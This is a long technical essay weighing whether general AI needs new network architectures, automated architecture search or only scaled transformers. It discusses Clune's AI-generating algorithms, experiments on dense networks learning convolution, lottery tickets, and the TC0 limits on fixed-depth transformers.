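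The group's projects cover more than architecture. Its Continuous Thought Machine changes the architecture by giving each artificial neuron its own small model and running the computation over many steps. Another project replaces the usual training method with one in which each part of the network adjusts itself using only local information, and has trained networks of up to 1,000 layers. Sakana AI accepts that scaling might achieve general intelligence but says it would still want systems that learn as efficiently as the brain, so its case for new research doesn't depend on the transformer failing.

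Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Now, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He expects new ideas, still developed on big computers, to matter more than further growth alone, but he doesn't say here that those ideas will be architectural.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to how much of the field's effort goes into language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026) quotes him in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years." The technical side of his critique is based on his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Under that definition, needing too much experience is a flaw whatever its cause, so the definition doesn't by itself imply that a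 new topology is needed.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says there is about a 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" needed for general intelligence are still missing. Otherwise, he says, existing techniques might scale up to it with some innovation. A missing idea could be a new memory system or a new way of training, so his figure isn't the probability that the transformer needs replacing.

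OpenAI's hiring of Noam Shazeer is similarly ambiguous. On June 17, 2026, the company told its staff that he was joining from Google, where he had been a technical lead on the Gemini models. According to 龙, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为"Transformer之父"*, he will explore new architectures and also keep developing the transformer, so OpenAI seems to be pursuing both.

### The San Francisco debate

The two camps met in San Francisco on May 5, 2026, at an event staged as a boxing match. Łukasz Kaiser, another co-inventor of the transformer, defended it. Jones, Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Adrian Kosowski, who invented Dragon Hatchling, opposed him. Kosowski's company hosted the event, and Stamirowska was one of the two moderators.

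Pathway's announcement, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), said that a "clapometer" would decide the winner by measuring applause. It named no benchmark, model size or deadline that would settle the technical question. This omission matters because both sides could be right. Kaiser also helped invent OpenAI's reasoning models, and that work has improved language models largely through reinforcement learning. More such progress would support the view that the transformer is adequate, but it wouldn't refute the position of Jones's company, which wants more efficient systems in any case.

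### The hardware lottery

If better architectures exist, they may not have won yet because they don't suit today's chips and software. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at doing huge numbers of multiplications at once. Neural networks took off only after researchers began running them on graphics chips developed for video games.

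On this argument, the transformer now has the advantage that neural networks once lacked, because chipmakers design for it and programmers have spent years making it fast. A new architecture that needs different operations looks slow before anyone has tuned it. Sakana AI notes, for example, that most of the brain is inactive at any moment, which saves energy, but current chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little when most of a network's values are zero. With NVIDIA, Sakana AI wrote software that made such "sparse" language models, with billions of weights, run faster and use less power on existing chips.

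Defenders of the transformer can reply that a good architecture should suit the hardware, since a design that trains faster on the same machines can learn from more data for the same money. The transformer would also keep some of this advantage on different chips, because during training it can process all the positions in a text at once. An LSTM has to process them in order because each step needs the result of the one before, and no chip can remove that dependence. But the preference for dense matrices over sparse ones owes more to the chips that companies chose to build.

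Counting arithmetic operations instead of time helps to separate an architecture's efficiency from how well it suits existing chips. Gundlach and colleagues measured the LSTM's disadvantage in FLOP, which don't depend on how quickly a chip performs them. Faster hardware can't explain that gap, although years of extra tuning might explain some of it. An alternative that needed fewer FLOP than a transformer but took longer to run would be a much better candidate for an architecture held back by existing chips, and it might justify designing new ones.

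## The case that architecture should be searched for or evolved

Some researchers think people should build a process that finds the right network instead of designing the network themselves. Jeff Clune made the fullest case for this view in *AI-GAs* (2019), where he calls such a process an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. It would start out simple and learn nearly everything needed to produce general intelligence, including the network's structure.

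Clune contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers first discover the parts that intelligence needs and then combine them. He lists nearly 60 candidate parts, from convolution and attention to planning and theory of mind (a grasp of what others are thinking). The parts interact, so one that works well in one system may fail in another. There are also far too many combinations to test, since even 30 optional parts can be combined in more than a billion ways. Clune thought combining the parts might take an effort like the Apollo program, while most research teams are small and publish papers about one part at a time.

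A year later, GPT-3 gained its range of abilities without any such assembly. Clune had allowed that only a few parts might be needed, but he said that learning everything from a few basic principles would resemble an AI-GA more than manual engineering. Applying the term to GPT-3 would be a loose use of it, because people chose GPT-3's architecture, training method and data, and an AI-GA is supposed to find all three automatically.

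### Clune's three pillars

The first of the three "pillars" of Clune's program is learning the architecture. An outer loop proposes architectures, an inner loop trains each one, and the outer loop keeps those that learn best. Clune points out that animal brains consist of many different modules wired together in particular ways, and he finds designing anything like that by hand daunting.

The second pillar is learning the learning algorithm. Clune and his colleagues have worked on networks in which some units control how fast connections change. Such a network can, in principle, switch learning on in the part that handles the current task and off everywhere else, which would reduce catastrophic forgetting. The outer loop has to find when to switch learning on and off. One of their methods limited forgetting in deep networks over a sequence of 600 tasks.

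The third pillar is generating the environments in which networks learn. Clune's example is POET, a program that trains simulated robots to cross obstacle courses. It begins with one easy course and one network. Once the network does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for every existing network. A copy of the best network trains on the new course while the original keeps training on the old one. Sometimes a network stops improving on its course, and progress resumes only after POET replaces it with a network trained on another course.

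Clune considers this pillar the hardest and least studied. A survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describes research on it as very sparse.

Only the first pillar is about architecture, and Clune admits that the boundaries between the pillars are loose. For example, an architecture search might discover a special component for rotating and rescaling images, but a recurrent network could learn to do this without any change to its structure. If that happens often, better training could produce many of the abilities that Clune expects from architecture search. He also rejects the label "evolutionary," because the outer loop could use gradient descent or another method.

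### From hand-designed parts to learned ones

Clune's main argument for learning the architecture is historical. He says AI researchers usually begin by programming a whole system by hand. When that fails, they design some of the components and let the system learn how to combine them. Eventually they have enough data and compute for the system to learn everything, and the result usually works better. Clune cites Sutton's Bitter Lesson, which is similar, but he applies it to the machinery of learning itself. The table shows how far his examples had moved from hand design toward learning by 2019.

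| Designed by hand | Learned or automated replacement | Progress by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Image features, such as edge detectors | Features learned by deep networks | Standard after 2012 |
| Components of speech and translation systems | Networks trained on the whole task | Standard |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | Automated tuning | Increasingly common |
| Learning algorithms | Algorithms found by an outer loop | Mostly small or simple problems |
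| Architectures | Automated search | Records on image tests |

Evolving architectures looked promising in 2019, when *Designing neural networks through neuroevolution* (Stanley, Clune and colleagues) reviewed work that produces networks by mutation and selection. An evolved design held the record at the time on ImageNet, an image-recognition test for which researchers had spent years designing networks by hand. In another experiment, evolution redesigned the basic unit of an LSTM. With 20 million weights in each network, the new unit did 15 percent better than the standard one at predicting text. It did no better at predicting music, but a unit evolved for music did 12 percent better.

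Since then, the biggest change in language models has gone against Clune's trend. Search had improved the existing LSTM design, but the evolved units did not become standard, and human researchers designed the transformer that replaced the LSTM.

The move to learned image features is also a weaker precedent for architecture search than it seems. Gradient descent gets feedback after each small batch of examples, whereas an architecture search usually must train a whole network to get one score. The networks that learned these features also kept convolution, so the best example in Clune's history combined learned weights with a hand-designed structure.

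Clune could reply that architecture search needs more time. Neural networks also performed worse than hand-designed image features for years before they had enough data and compute, and he expected search to replace hand design in "the years and decades to come." That may still happen, but such a long forecast is hard to test.

### When the goal misleads the search

Another argument is that pursuing a goal directly can lead a search into a dead end. Suppose a robot is 2 meters from an exit, but a wall blocks the way, and the only route around it first takes the robot 6 meters from the exit. A search that scores robots by how close they finish to the exit will favor those that press up against the wall. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive.

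Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards networks for behaving differently from earlier ones. In a maze, once many robots have finished against the same wall, finishing there again brings little reward, so the search spreads to other areas and eventually reaches the exit. There are only so many simple behaviors, so the search has to move on to more complex ones. In their experiments, novelty search solved a deceptive maze in fewer trials than a search that pursued the exit, and it produced two-legged robots that walked farther than those from a goal-based search.

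*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less guidance a score gives. Clune repeats Lehman and Stanley's example of trying to evolve human intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria would fail, so the test couldn't guide the search. A score can also lead a search away from its goal. Microwave ovens came from radar research, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to them.

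If this is true of architectures, a company that keeps only the designs with the lowest loss may discard one that could have led to something much better. Sakana AI similarly warns that the first move to a new approach may look like a step backward.

Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is "not a panacea," and Clune doubts that novelty alone could reproduce what evolution did. He prefers quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best solution of each kind. In an architecture search, that might mean keeping the best network for each combination of size and memory use, even if most are worse than the best network overall. A descendant of one network could then replace the network kept in another category.

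Experience with language models weakens the argument as applied to scaling. Unlike an IQ test given to bacteria, prediction loss provides useful feedback from the start of training. GPT-3's unplanned skills came from training on that one fixed objective. The loss has been far less deceptive than the maze, though it may still mislead a search for the next architecture.

Clune, Lehman and Stanley have since questioned whether low loss is enough. With Akarsh Kumar, they proposed that training toward a specific objective tends to produce "fractured" and "entangled" representations (Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*). A fractured network stores what should be one piece of knowledge in several disconnected places. In an entangled network, behaviors that should be independent interfere with each other. Kumar and his colleagues also question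 the common belief that representations improve with scale.

Earlier evidence on whether other kinds of search do better is mixed. Clune reports that small networks for drawing pictures became more compact and modular when people kept changing the goal, so that a small mutation could turn a smile into a frown. But networks evolved by novelty search did not adapt to new tasks any faster, although he had expected them to.

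### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of this view is that general intelligence requires open-ended evolution of structure, a process that keeps producing new and more complex networks without a final goal. Stanley and colleagues call it an intriguing possibility, which they don't claim to have shown, that such intelligence is so complex that it "is only possible to discover through an open-ended process."

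The main evidence for searching for or evolving architectures is natural evolution. Clune calls it the only approach we know can work, since it has already produced human minds. That one success can't show that every other approach will fail, and Clune doesn't claim it does. In 2019 he thought an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would probably produce general intelligence before manual engineering did, though he was very uncertain and believed either could come first.

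The strong form becomes true by definition if human science counts as an open-ended process. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes science as open-ended. By that description, the transformer also came from an open-ended process, and no human invention could count against the claim. The strong form is informative only if it means an automated search, in which case a generally intelligent system built on a human-designed transformer would refute it.

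The weak form of the case is that automated search can find better architectures than human designers can. This is a claim about efficiency, so it could be true even if a large enough transformer would reach general intelligence anyway. Miikkulainen (2025) expresses a similar hope in *neuroevolution book*, where he introduces a textbook he co-wrote that looks ahead to AI finding solutions that "often elude human designers." One of the textbook's chapters, *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, says more modestly that standard models work well in many cases and that applications could often benefit from even small optimizations.

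### After large language models

These researchers still pursue open-ended search, but the success of language models has changed what they search for. Clune gave a talk in April 2026 called *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models*. The recent papers listed in *Jeff Clune CV* include one on self-improving agents and another on finding better memory designs for agents. He has co-founded a startup, Recursive Superintelligence, which applies open-ended search to self-improving AI.

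Stanley now leads a nine-person team at Lila Sciences, a company that wants to automate scientific research. In earlier work with colleagues at OpenAI, he and Lehman used language models to suggest changes to programs. Random mutations usually break a program, but a language model can propose changes likely to be interesting.

This newer work often starts from a language model whose architecture people designed, which is very different from evolving a brain-like network from nothing. It fits Clune's 2019 prediction that the manual and automated approaches would feed into each other, but it gives little support to the strong form of the argument.

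Miikkulainen is more critical of scaling. He writes for Cognizant that even as models grow larger, "they remain confined to the boundaries of their training," and he wants evolution to add exploration and diversity. But *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, another chapter of his textbook, says that open-endedness is still a challenge for artificial evolution, especially when the goal is a generally intelligent agent.

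### The cost of testing candidates

One objection is that testing architectures takes too much compute. Training 10,000 candidates with 1 billion weights each, on 20 billion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the search finds a design with a compute multiplier of 1.25, the final training run needs a fifth less compute. The search then saves compute overall only if that run would otherwise have needed more than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 19 times what GPT-3 used. It saves none if the design's advantage disappears in larger models.

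Clune replies that training deep networks also seemed to take a lot of computing power in 2010, and that search programs can estimate how good a candidate is with less computation. In the ImageNet work, for example, the program evolved small modules on an easier task, and the researchers then stacked them into a larger network. A company that plans many large training runs can also spread the cost of one search over all of them.

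This is a reasonable defense of the weak form, but the strong form is harder to defend because an open-ended search has to generate environments and learning algorithms as well as architectures. Natural evolution used what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation," and he hopes to capture evolution's essential principles without copying the whole process. He also concedes that the manual approach uses compute more efficiently and may succeed before AI-GAs have the compute they need.

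### The limits of the search space

The other objection is that a search can find only what its designers have allowed it to express. A program that rearranges convolutional layers will never produce attention. POET can make its courses hillier or widen the gaps in them, but it can't produce a door or a game of chess.

Human designers also have limited imaginations, so this doesn't show that they would do better than a search. A search can sometimes find a structure that nobody put in directly. Stanley and colleagues describe a method that combined evolution with gradient descent and reinvented convolution. The researchers hadn't specified convolution, but they had made connection weights depend on the positions of the units, which made such a pattern easier to find.

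Clune's more ambitious answer is a "Darwin Complete" search space, his term for one that contains every possible learning environment. One way to build it is to have a neural network generate the training data. In an early test, such a network learned to produce images for training a second network to recognize handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits to people, but the second network learned four times as fast from them as from real ones.

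A larger space is also harder to search. Clune acknowledges that his data-generating networks may be too expressive to search effectively, and suggests restricting them to worlds with realistic physics, which would reintroduce some human design to save compute. More recently, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jeff Clune* (2025), he and his collaborators have used large language models to help explore such spaces. A language model can steer the search away from many useless candidates, but it learned what looks promising from human writing and code, so it may also favor ideas that people already have.

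## Whether training can supply the structure that a designer or a search would

Evolution helped one program reinvent convolution, but ordinary training might do so without any search over structures. In a dense network, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. A zero weight acts as a missing connection, so a dense network contains all the sparser networks that use the same units. Convolution is a good test of whether training finds one of them, because we know what the result should look like.

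### Convolution as a matrix

A single-channel image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers. A 3×3 convolution computes each output pixel from the input pixel in the same place and its eight neighbors, using the same nine weights at every position. If pixels beyond the edge count as zero ("zero padding"), the output is also 32 by 32.

A dense layer with the same inputs and outputs has a weight for every input-output pair, or 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. To copy the convolution, it needs nine non-zero weights for each of the 900 interior outputs, six for each of the 120 edge outputs and four for each of the four corner outputs. That makes 8,836 non-zero weights, or 0.84 percent of the matrix.

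Training would therefore have to discover both locality, by setting the other 1,039,740 weights to zero, and weight sharing, by giving the remaining 8,836 weights only nine different values in the right pattern. Nothing in the dense layer favors either. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann point out in *Scaling MLPs* (2023) that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a dense network but badly harms a convolutional one.

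### What universal approximation guarantees

People often cite the universal approximation theorem as proof that a simple network can learn anything. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute

φ(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), for j = 1 to h

Here x is the list of inputs, h is the number of hidden units, σ is the non-linear function that each unit applies, and the other symbols are weights and biases. The theorem states that a network with a continuous σ can approximate every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Approximating f means that, for every error ε above zero, some choice of h, weights and biases keeps φ(x) within ε of f(x) everywhere on that set.

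George Cybenko proved a version of the universal approximation theorem for S-shaped activation functions in 1989, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2024) credits the exact condition for the theorem to Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken.

Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a network of S-shaped units can approximate any continuous curve. With large enough weights, each unit becomes almost a step. The difference between two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights add up to something close to the curve. Polynomial units fail because a sum of degree-3 polynomials, for example, never has a degree above 3, however many units the network has.

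The theorem doesn't limit how many hidden units this takes. Chong (2020), in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, showed that when f is a polynomial of degree d in n inputs, the binomial coefficient "n + d choose d" gives a sufficient number. For our 1,024 pixels, that is 525,825 units at degree 2 and about 180 million at degree 3. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size is large enough.

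The theorem also doesn't establish how much data training needs or whether gradient descent will find the right weights. Chong showed that it almost always still holds when the first layer's connection weights are random and fixed, so it doesn't show that networks learn useful structure.

The theorem also does not favor one architecture, since Halverson cites a similar one for transformers that receive information about each token's position. Both results cover only inputs of bounded size, so they do not show whether a network of fixed depth can solve problems of any length.

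### Whether dense networks learn convolution

Early attempts to train dense networks on images went badly. In 2017, Urban and colleagues concluded that deep convolutional networks do need to be both deep and convolutional. Even when their dense networks were trained to imitate a convolutional one, they reached only 74.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test of sorting small color photographs into ten categories.

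In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) separated locality from weight sharing. He started with a network with one convolutional layer followed by two dense layers. He then made a "locally connected" version, which kept the same connections but gave each position its own weights, and a fully dense version with 256 million weights.

| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy after 400 passes through the data | After 4,000 passes |
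|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Locally connected | 81.5% | 85.9% |
| Dense | 72.8% | 78.6% |

After the longer training, removing weight sharing lowered performance by about one percentage point, and removing locality lowered it by another seven. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) also finds, in a theoretical analysis, that sparse connections help convolutional networks generalize even without weight sharing.

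Neyshabur then changed the dense network's training rule to his own method, β-LASSO, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and sets any weight below a threshold to zero. Accuracy rose to 85.2 percent, almost as high as with built-in local connections. The first layer kept fewer weights than the locally connected version had, and most of them connected to small patches of the image. The method uses no information about which pixels are neighbors, so the network had learned locality from the images.

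The dense network did not learn weight sharing, which Neyshabur left for future work. He tuned how strongly training shrank the weights for each dataset, and found that stronger shrinking in the first layer worked better. He also took the network's layer sizes from the convolutional one. Under standard training, a dense network with those sizes scored 78.6 percent, while an ordinary one with as many weights and layers but a narrower first layer scored 75.1 percent. Some of the design work had therefore moved from choosing the connections to choosing the training rule and the layer widths.

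Even plain gradient descent can produce local connections if the data are suitable. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a dense network with 100 hidden units to distinguish two kinds of artificial 28×28 image, one with a finer texture than the other. The network was right more than 98 percent of the time. About half of its hidden units came to respond to one small region each, while the others developed wave-like patterns across the image. In related runs with more units, the small regions covered the whole input, and the weights closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

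The network needed sharp edges in the images to develop local units. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained a network on blurrier images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels, it did only slightly worse but developed no local units. Where local structure appeared, the network had approximated weight sharing by learning many similar filters separately. That took a lot of data, with one run using about 40 million examples of images only 20 pixels wide.

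Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated how much weight sharing shortens training in a simplified setting. A convolutional "teacher" network labels random inputs, each with P positions. Two "student" networks with local connections learn to reproduce the labels, but only one shares its weights across positions. If the positions are statistically independent, both students follow the same learning path, and the one without sharing takes exactly P times as many steps. This makes sense because a shared filter learns from every position in an example, while each separate filter learns from only one.

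A 32×32 image has 1,024 positions, so the penalty could in principle be about a thousandfold. However, nearby pixels in real images are strongly correlated, and Mori and Weber found that correlation can shrink the advantage of weight sharing. With noisy labels and well-tuned learning rates, the student without sharing did better early in training, but the convolutional student later overtook it. Correlation and long training may explain why weight sharing made so little difference in Neyshabur's experiment. Dense networks can be at a larger disadvantage because they also lack locality. Mori and Weber cite a 2021 proof that on some tasks dense networks need quadratically more examples than convolutional networks.

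### Using more data instead

Bachmann and colleagues tried to overcome this handicap with scale. They used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of dense layers, and added normalization and connections that bypass layers. Trained only on CIFAR-10, their best MLP scored 75.4 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. A 124-million-weight MLP scored 94.2 percent after they trained it on about 12 million other labeled images and then adapted it to CIFAR-10.

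The improvement was less complete on ImageNet, which has more categories and finer distinctions between them. The MLP scored 43.3 percent, or 51.5 percent when its predictions were averaged over 100 crops of each image. ResNet18 scored 69.7 percent, though it saw the images at full resolution while the MLP saw them at 64 by 64 pixels.

The MLP also depended on data augmentation, in which researchers randomly flip, crop and blend the training images. After seeing the 12 million images, a smaller MLP scored 69.9 percent on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 91.5 percent with it. Cropping a picture of a cat in several ways teaches the network that the cat's position doesn't matter, which is close to what convolution builds in. The researchers therefore used the data to supply some of the knowledge they had removed from the architecture.

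More data, rather than a larger network, was the main substitute for the missing structure. Bachmann and colleagues found that when an MLP's compute budget grows, most of the increase should go to training on more examples. With 100 times the compute, the best MLP has about 5 times as many weights and is trained on about 20 times as many examples. For a transformer, both numbers grow about tenfold. Scaling can make up for a poor architecture here, but only if there is enough data.

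### Convolution against attention

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply attention to them, have less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks. They began to displace convolutional networks around 2020, and many researchers concluded that they scaled better. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) challenged that conclusion with an updated convolutional network that competed well with the best vision transformers.

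Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with much more compute in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labeled images, then adapted them to ImageNet. They compared the results with published scores for vision transformers, estimating how long the transformers would have taken to train on the same Google chips.

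| Network | Main operation | Training time (core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Attention | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Attention | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Attention | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The comparison is imperfect because the transformers had trained on an earlier, 3-billion-image version of the dataset, and the NFNets were designed to run well on these chips. Still, the results show no clear, meaningful advantage for either operation. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and passes gradients stably through its layers. An architecture still has to meet those conditions, but several quite different architectures meet them.

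Training can also supply some of what the transformer lacks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that transformers can learn to respond more consistently to shifted or otherwise transformed inputs than networks with that consistency built in. All this evidence comes from vision, though, and mostly from labeling photographs, so it doesn't show whether convolution would have worked as well as attention for language.

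### Learning from examples without attention

GPT-3's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt is a better test for language models, since many explanations of it rely on attention. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) checked whether plain MLPs can do it too. In one task, each input contained several pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule, plus a new x whose y the network had to predict. The rule changed from one input to the next, so memorizing it didn't help.

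With enough compute, MLPs and transformers both came close to the best possible predictions. But the MLPs got worse quickly as the list of examples grew. Beyond 26 examples, they learned nothing from the list and did about as well as always guessing zero. An MLP-Mixer, which also has no attention but applies the same small networks across parts of the input, kept working on much longer lists. Some reuse of weights across the list was therefore enough to avoid the plain MLP's problem, even without attention.

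On other tasks, the MLPs did better than transformers while using less compute. In one, the networks had to find the odd one out among six points, five of which belonged to the same cluster. Tong and Pehlevan also built a network that could use only hand-picked comparisons between points, and it was the most efficient of all on this task. The same structure was an obstacle on a very similar task, in which the points lay along a line. There the network failed completely until the researchers added more layers, while the plain MLP still worked.

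These tasks are tiny compared with language, and the networks had an unlimited supply of new examples. Tong and Pehlevan expect transformers to do better when data are scarce.

### Lottery tickets

If dense networks contain good sparse ones, it should be possible to extract them. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, removed the smallest fifth of its weights, reset the rest to their original random values and trained it again, repeating this many times. With a 266,000-weight network for recognizing handwritten digits, the version that kept 21 percent of its weights reached its lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than the full network did. Even with 3.6 percent left, it performed as well as the full network.

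Frankle and Carbin called these small networks "winning tickets." To test whether the connections alone explained their success, they took a ticket with 21 percent of the full network's connections and gave it new random starting weights. It then took 2.5 times as long to learn and was half a percentage point less accurate. On a harder image task, some of the sparse structures helped a little even with new weights, but most of the benefit still depended on the original ones. The tickets' success therefore came from combining a topology with lucky starting values, not from a better topology that anyone could reuse.

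Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that size helps partly because a larger network contains many more combinations of connections and starting weights, so training is more likely to find a good one. If they are right, training a dense network is already a kind of search for "winning tickets", sparse subnetworks that train well on their own, but it requires computation for the whole dense network. Finding a ticket with 21 percent of the weights takes about seven rounds of training before the ticket itself is trained. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that winning tickets exist broadly but that identifying them before training is still impractical.

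Later work has made the role of topology look less clear. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that researchers found winning tickets in larger networks, including transformers, by resetting weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial ones. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues found in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) that networks differ in how much they depend on the pattern of connections and on the starting weights.

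*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on language models already trained on text works even when it updates only a random subset of the weights, if the subset is large enough. No special subset seems necessary at that stage, although the rest of the trained network remains in place. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) shows that training can create sparse channels of strong connections regardless of the data, so a pattern in a trained network isn't necessarily a solution to its task.

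### What "no free lunch" implies

David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem is the basis of a mathematical argument that no single architecture could ever be enough. The theorem implies that if every possible way of labeling the data is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on examples they haven't seen, which is 50 percent when there are two labels.

The functions OR and XOR agree on three of the four possible input pairs and differ only when both inputs are 1. A learner that has seen only the other three pairs cannot tell which function it is learning. If both functions are equally likely, any guess about the fourth pair will be right half the time.

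A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, an assumption about which answers are more likely before it sees the data. But this doesn't mean that every problem needs its own architecture. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the theorem averages over mostly random labelings, which have no pattern to learn. Fewer than one in 500,000 random bit strings can be compressed by 20 bits or more, while real datasets can often be compressed a great deal. A general learner only has to do well on problems like those in the real world, which share a tendency toward simple patterns.

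Neural networks seem to share that tendency toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues turned data tables, such as records used to predict airline delays, into images with one pixel for each column of the table. Convolutional networks learned to classify these images well, even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. Language models with random weights also generated simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would produce them. One architecture can therefore work across very different problems, though this doesn't show that any existing architecture is general enough for every task people can do.

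Goldblum and colleagues also note that a program for a nearly state-of-the-art vision network can fit in 280 characters. A good architecture may contain very little information, but a dense network has to learn it from millions of examples. This is a reason to expect good design to save a lot of data, even where training could eventually succeed without it.

### Necessity, cost and who supplies the structure

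These experiments mostly concern efficiency. They are evidence against the claim that convolution is necessary for images of a fixed size, because a dense layer can represent the same function as a convolutional layer and training can learn at least part of the structure. None of them tests whether a dense network could reach general capability.

A dense network would need an enormous number of weights to process language. For example, a dense layer that takes in 1,000 tokens, each represented by 512 numbers as in the original transformer, and produces an output of the same size would have 262 billion weights. That is more than all of GPT-3, and the layer could not accept a longer text without new weights. A transformer avoids both problems by using the same weights at every position, so it would be the practical choice even if the dense layer could represent everything it does. The transformer's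 built-in structure could also become necessary if a less structured network needed more text than exists.

The evidence favors the view that structure comes from both training and human design. Gradient descent found locality without a separate architecture search, but people chose the layer sizes, the penalty on weights or the ways of altering images that made it work.

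## Whether a network of fixed depth can reason at any length

A dense layer can represent a convolution, so training can in principle find one, but for some reasoning problems there may be no setting of a transformer's weights that works. In a single pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A 32-layer transformer therefore performs about 32 sequential steps, whether it reads ten words or ten thousand. Making the layers wider lets it do more in each step but doesn't add steps.

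If a problem needs more rounds of computation as its input grows, any network of fixed depth must fail beyond some input length, and adding layers only increases that length. This is the strongest formal argument that scaling a fixed architecture can't be enough.

### Tracking five balls

Suppose balls A, B, C, D and E sit in positions 1 to 5. Given a list of swaps, the task is to say where each ball ends up. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this problem to represent many others, such as following a chess game or working out what a computer program does.

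Swapping the contents of positions 1 and 3 gives C B A D E. Swapping 3 and 5 then gives C B E D A, and swapping 2 and 4 gives C D E B A, so ball A is now in position 5. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, A would have ended in position 3, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to locate it. A light switch is easier to track because only the number of flips matters.

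The obvious method handles one swap at a time, which takes n steps for n swaps. A faster method combines neighboring swaps in pairs. Any series of swaps amounts to one of 120 rearrangements of the five balls, and a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries gives the result of doing any two in sequence. Eight swaps become four rearrangements in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. This method needs 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of n, but it has no upper limit.

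A network would have to be enormously wide to replace rounds with width. There are ten possible swaps of two balls, so a single table covering every list of 20 swaps would need 10²⁰ entries.

### The TC⁰ bound

Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with logic circuits, which are loop-free networks of gates that turn 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that enough processors working at once can solve in constant time.

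*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ in one pass. The proof assumes that the transformer stores each number in O(log n) bits, that is, in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. For a million tokens, the logarithm is about 20, and 20 bits are just enough to record a position in the text.

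Proofs about what transformers can compute depend on the numerical precision they assume. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any computer relied on numbers of unlimited precision, which real machines don't have. At the other extreme, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers whose precision stays constant as the text grows fall into a weaker class than TC⁰, one without majority gates. On long enough inputs, such a transformer can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

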